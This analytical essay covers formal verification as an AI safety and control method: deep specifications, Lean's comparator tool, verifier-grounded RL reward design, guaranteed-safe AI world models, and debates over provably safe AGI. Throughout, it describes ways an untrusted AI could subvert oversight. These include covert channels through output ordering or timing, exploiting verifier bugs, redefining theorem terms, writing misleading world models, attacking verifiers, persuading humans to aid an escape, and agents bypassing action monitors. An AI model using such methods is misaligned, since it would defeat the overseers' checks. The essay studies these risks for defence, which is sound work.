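### What a hostile implementer can still choose

A good specification restricts even a programmer who wants to do harm. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, Chlipala argues that its author doesn't need to list the possible attacks. The argument is about code injection, in which an attacker sends input that makes a program run the attacker's own code:

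1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that some program could produce.
2. Suppose a verified program had a flaw that let an attacker run any code.
3. The attacker could then run code that produces the forbidden behaviour.
4. The program would therefore violate its specification, which contradicts the proof.

Even a weak specification can be enough to rule out an attacker taking over a service. If the specification says that the service may output only positive numbers, an attacker who took it over could violate the specification by making it output zero. A valid proof that the service meets the specification therefore rules out any such takeover.

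The proof has to cover the level where the attack happens. Theorems about lean-zip's code didn't rule out the memory fault in Lean's runtime, because they assumed the runtime was correct. An end-to-end proof down to machine code closes most such gaps. The theorem must also apply to malicious input, which a convenient precondition could exclude.

Even when takeovers are ruled out, a hostile programmer can still misbehave in many ways. If a service only has to output positive numbers, the programmer could make it return 7 to every request. A programmer can also use any freedom in the specification to send secret messages. Suppose a program sorts employees by salary and may list ties in either order. The order of each tied pair could reveal one bit of a password, and the output would still meet the specification.

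Specifications that allow only one output remove this freedom. According to *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*, any two implementations of the same deep specification behave equivalently in whatever program uses them. Henniger and colleagues require functions in Djinnlang to have specifications that allow only one output. The language model must prove that exactly one output satisfies the specification for each valid input, so it cannot influence what the function returns. They describe this as a strong form of AI control, meaning a method for using an AI model safely even if it tries to subvert the people overseeing it. In their view, people almost never need to read the generated code.

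But the guarantee covers only what the specification counts as output. Henniger and colleagues warn that the model still controls performance, so it could write code that leaks secrets through its running time or becomes extremely slow on chosen inputs. The password checker described earlier has only one permitted answer for each guess, but its timing can still reveal the password. Verifier bugs are another danger, because a model that exploited one would be working without supervision.

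Engineers can bring some of these matters into the specification. The garage-door server, for example, has fixed limits on its memory use. Researchers have also verified small security devices down to each hardware cycle, so that their timing reveals nothing the specification doesn't allow. Henniger and colleagues think highly timing-sensitive cryptographic code will probably remain out of reach for languages like Djinnlang, though they want to add ways to specify limits on running time.

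The xv6 theorem leaves similar gaps. It restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it does respond. That is good evidence about an ordinary kernel, but a hostile programmer could write one that responds normally until someone creates a file with a particular name, then freezes. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets.

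### Keeping the statement fixed

All of this assumes that the proof checker receives the specification a person approved. An untrusted prover could change the meaning of a theorem without changing its wording. For example, it could redefine "in order" so that every list qualifies, and the theorem "the output is in order" would then hold for any list the program returned.

Lean's comparator tool guards against this by comparing two files. According to *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, the user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with a gap in place of the proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The tool replays the proof and checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, and that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.

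The user must not have compiled the solution file beforehand, because compiling a hostile one could alter the challenge file. A contributor to Lean's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends making a challenge file even for a finished project, because the file gives reviewers a short version of the statement to read.

The tool also allows a challenge to leave a definition for the prover to fill in, which creates a loophole. In Reservoir's example, the prover must define an answer and prove that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true exactly when the answer is. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover can define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover supplies a definition. The same applies to software. If a security theorem is about "authorised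 users" and the AI system defines who is authorised, it has written part of the top-level specification.

Verified programs need another precaution, because Lean's `implemented_by` keyword lets an author have the compiler use different code for a function, and the proof doesn't cover that code. *SafeVerify*, another tool that compares a submission with a trusted target, doesn't detect the keyword. Its Reservoir page suggests searching the source code for it.

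Developers can impose the same discipline during training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs and proofs for specifications that had to come back unchanged. A model earns up to 1 point for the weighted share of proof obligations it meets, plus 2 points for a complete proof. Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations in advance, so a model can't gain by adding easy ones, such as the invariant "true". They chose the penalties to produce this order:

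| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| A partial proof with the specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

After training, the model produced verified programs for 93.5 percent of unseen tasks in one collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1 percent. In a second collection, based on real Python projects, the share rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. The proofs in the second collection are about separate models of the projects' behaviour. When the agent also had to change the projects themselves, 72.5 percent of its changes passed the projects' own tests.

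Ma and colleagues' check compares the returned specification only with the one the model received. The cowbell program that always returned 0 would pass, because its specification was already too weak when the model received it.

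## Specifications for AI systems that act in the world

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems that drive cars, screen DNA orders or give medical advice. The specification then has to describe what happens to people as well as what the program returns. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general plan and argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

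Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder that started the Safeguarded AI programme to pay for work of this kind.

### A theorem about a modelled world

The plan has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that people find acceptable;
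- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

In the paper's notation, the AI system is a policy π, which chooses each action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification φ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, which has to fall in a permitted range, for example:

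> φ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999

The model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. An engineer may know how often a brake fails but not how likely a stranger is to step into the road. The model can then include everything the stranger might do, and the verifier has to show that the result holds for each possibility.

The theorem is only about the modelled world, so the world model is part of the top-level specification, and a bad model can make the theorem vacuous. If the model contains no pedestrians, every policy satisfies "the car hits no pedestrian". The xv6 project had a small case of this when its AI agents assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot.

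Engineers can test a world model by comparing its predictions with events, but small errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps, in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second. The theorem then guarantees a 99.6 percent chance of avoiding harm for an hour and 92 percent for a day, but only about 7 percent for a month. The real risk may be much lower than these figures imply, because a wrong prediction needn't lead to harm, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

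Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong. They also want a trustworthy backup system, since nobody can safely switch off a car's controller while the car is moving.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. It argues that a hostile AGI will very likely find the weakness in a system that can't be proven safe, but that no amount of intelligence would let it do what is provably impossible.

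Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* proposes extending to physical machines Necula and Lee's scheme, in which an operating system runs only code that carries a valid proof. Chips would not run programs without a proof of compliance, and drones would not fly without one. The paper illustrates this with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Provably safe machines would block the plan at each stage.

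They expect the programs that run under these rules to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. A neural network would discover a method, and other tools would turn it into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool extracted a trained network's method for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. His group then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark also suggests making AGI illegal if its developers can't give at least a quantitative safety bound.

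The argument from impossibility is sound within limits, but "provably impossible" always means impossible under a particular model and specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's specifications also vary widely in how hard they are to write. A chip that runs only code with a valid proof has a fairly clear specification, but the master rule at the top of their hierarchy "might encode basic human values", and nobody knows how to write such a rule.

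### What counts as harm

Harm, unlike sorting or a programming language, has no agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation gets a default utility that represents what is normal there. An action then causes harm if both of these hold:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. Some other action would have led to a better outcome.

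Suppose a medical system chooses drug A for an infection. The patient recovers but loses some hearing, an outcome with utility 0.7. Drug B would have led to a full recovery, with utility 1, so the second condition holds. Whether the first condition holds depends on the default. The system did no harm if "normal" means no treatment, with utility 0.2, but it harmed the patient if "normal" means what a good doctor would have achieved, say 0.9.

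Both versions are precise, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use. Somebody has to supply the default and decide how bad hearing loss is. The formal definition is still useful because it makes these decisions visible. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The usual lack of an oracle is also a worse problem for these systems. With a sorting function, one user can say which output is right. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, defines validation as ensuring that a system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society", and those needs can conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the acceptable risks through collective deliberation, but deliberation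 can't settle every case in advance.

If engineers use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of hospital admissions, it may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A planner that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes the specification is in effect also searching for gaps in the specification, and it can find one without having hostile aims.

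Another approach is to make the specification deliberately too strong, for example by requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. For sorting, a specification that is too strong only excludes some good programs, but for an AI that acts in the world, it may exclude nearly everything people want the AI to do.

Some safety requirements are easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally specify when a car's camera software has recognised a pedestrian correctly, since that depends on what the pixels show. A requirement that the car not hit anyone is much easier to state, given a model of where people and cars are, because collisions are physical events with clear boundaries. It is harder to state a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how.

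### AI help with the model and the specification

A person can write a world model for an aircraft controller by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, so they propose that AI systems learn or write such models. They also expect AI to help with specifications by suggesting new ones, criticising proposals and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AGI helping to ensure that nothing is missing.

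Having an untrusted AI system write the world model would give it some influence over the part that the proof can't check. People can safely use a case on which two specifications differ, no matter who found it. But if an AI system writes the world model, a person has to notice what the model omits.

Comparing the model with past data gives little protection against a hostile author. The model could predict everything on record correctly and be wrong only about an unprecedented situation that the system's own plan would create. Dalrymple and colleagues say that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so even a model written in good faith would have to make predictions far outside its data.

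They rank methods by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models that human experts have fully audited rank above those that people have only tested. A comprehensive specification that people write by hand ranks above one whose parts an AI system wrote and people audited. The highest-ranked specification encodes everything people might want in every context. The ranking doesn't show that anyone can reach these levels. An expert might manage to audit a model of a brake, but fully auditing a model of human behaviour seems infeasible.

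### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the claims made for the whole approach are too strong. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software had no internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

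He has five objections:

1. Proofs are about symbols. Self-driving cars rely on rough models of the road, so nobody can prove that they won't crash.
2. The worst threats are too complex to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.
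4. AI won't solve these problems in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on them, so an AGI at the level of a human expert may not be enough.
5. Users can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine may contain a defect or a hidden back door, and a chatbot's users can't inspect it at all.

One reply that appears with Dickson's post argues that he attacks a broader proposal than his opponents made. It says that building a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues list such a machine among their easier goals, but their worked example also requires a system to reject sequences that could help produce anything harmful to health, with the risk below a set bound. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to design only molecules that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson's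 objection is very strong against these two broader goals, but it doesn't affect a synthesiser that only has to block certain known pathogens.

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. He adds that proving something about a system doesn't always require simulating it. For example, a short proof that energy stays constant shows that a weight on an ideal spring will stay within fixed limits arbitrarily far into the future. He concedes that nobody is likely to predict an intelligent system's behaviour in that much detail, but he thinks people can still constrain it.

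He also compares the plan to building bridges. Engineers have rules for safe bridges, and people rightly trust the results. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, an AI system could submit a design with a proof that it follows them. This would be valuable, but the proof wouldn't show that the rules make bridges safe. People trust the rules because of theory, experiments and long experience. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Nobody has comparable experience with plans by advanced AI systems, and failures of those plans may do too much harm for people to learn from them in the same way.

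Omohundro's more fundamental answer is that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, so models could in principle be based on them. Another commenter objects that someone who knew only those laws couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements, each of which introduces assumptions.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Such results concern the hardest cases, so Omohundro can reply that engineers should design systems that avoid those cases.

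Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also accept probability bounds where a full proof is impossible. This is a fair answer to the first objection, though it gives up some of the appeal of proofs. Dickson thinks an estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time is much less useful than a guarantee that it never will.

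The xv6 project provides evidence for both sides of the fourth objection. AI agents wrote its proofs, but people had to correct the agents' choice of abstractions. Dickson had expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling and specification.

### Proving things about the software around the AI

A more modest programme tries to contain an AI system without making claims about its goals or what its plans do to the world. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a 2026 post, describes the idea as using formal methods to put AI in a box, and says it is about "the box, not the monster you put in it". An untrusted model has to prove that its code meets a specification people wrote, and other proofs cover the infrastructure the model could attack. In his replies to Dickson, Omohundro likewise says he is focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks.

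Engineers can specify many of these properties today. One is that process p cannot write to file f:

> For every run of the system and every step that p takes in that run, f has the same contents before and after the step.

Every term in the specification "no step of process p writes to file f" has a meaning, because the operating system's designers have already defined processes, steps and files. The specification can still be too weak, because p may be able to control what f contains by asking another process to write to it. A stronger version requires that f end up the same whatever p does. An engineer can understand the difference, pick the right version and prove it.

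The specification "This plan does not endanger people" has no such starting point. Driving to work endangers people slightly, so the author has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what to compare it with.

| Requirement | What somebody has to define first |
|---|---|
| This process cannot write to that file | Processes, files and write operations |
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The login procedure, and who should have credentials |
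| The DNA synthesiser refuses the sequences on a list | The list, and what counts as a match |
| The DNA synthesiser makes nothing harmful | Every effect a sequence could have on people, and harm |
| This plan does not endanger people | All the plan's consequences, danger, and acceptable risk |

Tegmark and Omohundro call the login requirement "quite easy" to write, but they also say that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock proved to open only for the right code would have met its specification but offered little protection against anyone who tried the obvious guess.

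Requirements about other people's systems are much harder. A commenter on Dickson's post thinks engineers could prove that a program behaves as intended even under attack, but sees no way to prove that it will never harm another program. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including faults nobody has discovered.

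The post on formal oversight acknowledges similar gaps. Code can satisfy every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified. A very capable AI might attack the verifier, or escape by persuading a person to act for it. Another of Dickson's commenters points out that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agrees that this problem is "potentially huge". *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly favours using AI to build verified software but says that doing so is no substitute for work on AI safety.

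Limits on single actions may also do little to make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of AI agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. Monitors blocked 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study of one kind of task, and Dantas and colleagues warn that further research could change such figures a great deal. The result is still plausible, because someone who forbids actions one at a time has to foresee every route to the bad outcome. The alternative is to forbid the outcome itself, which is hard to define.

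Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that in mid-2026 no system gave formal safety guarantees for an AI agent's whole task. They say one of the most important open problems is translating requirements into formal specifications without changing their meaning. The post on formal oversight says nobody has "even remotely solved" how to make specifications easier to write, and that the programme probably can't succeed until somebody does. A commenter there thinks better tools would only move the difficulty, because someone would still have to judge whether the finished specification describes the world accurately. The post's author agreed.
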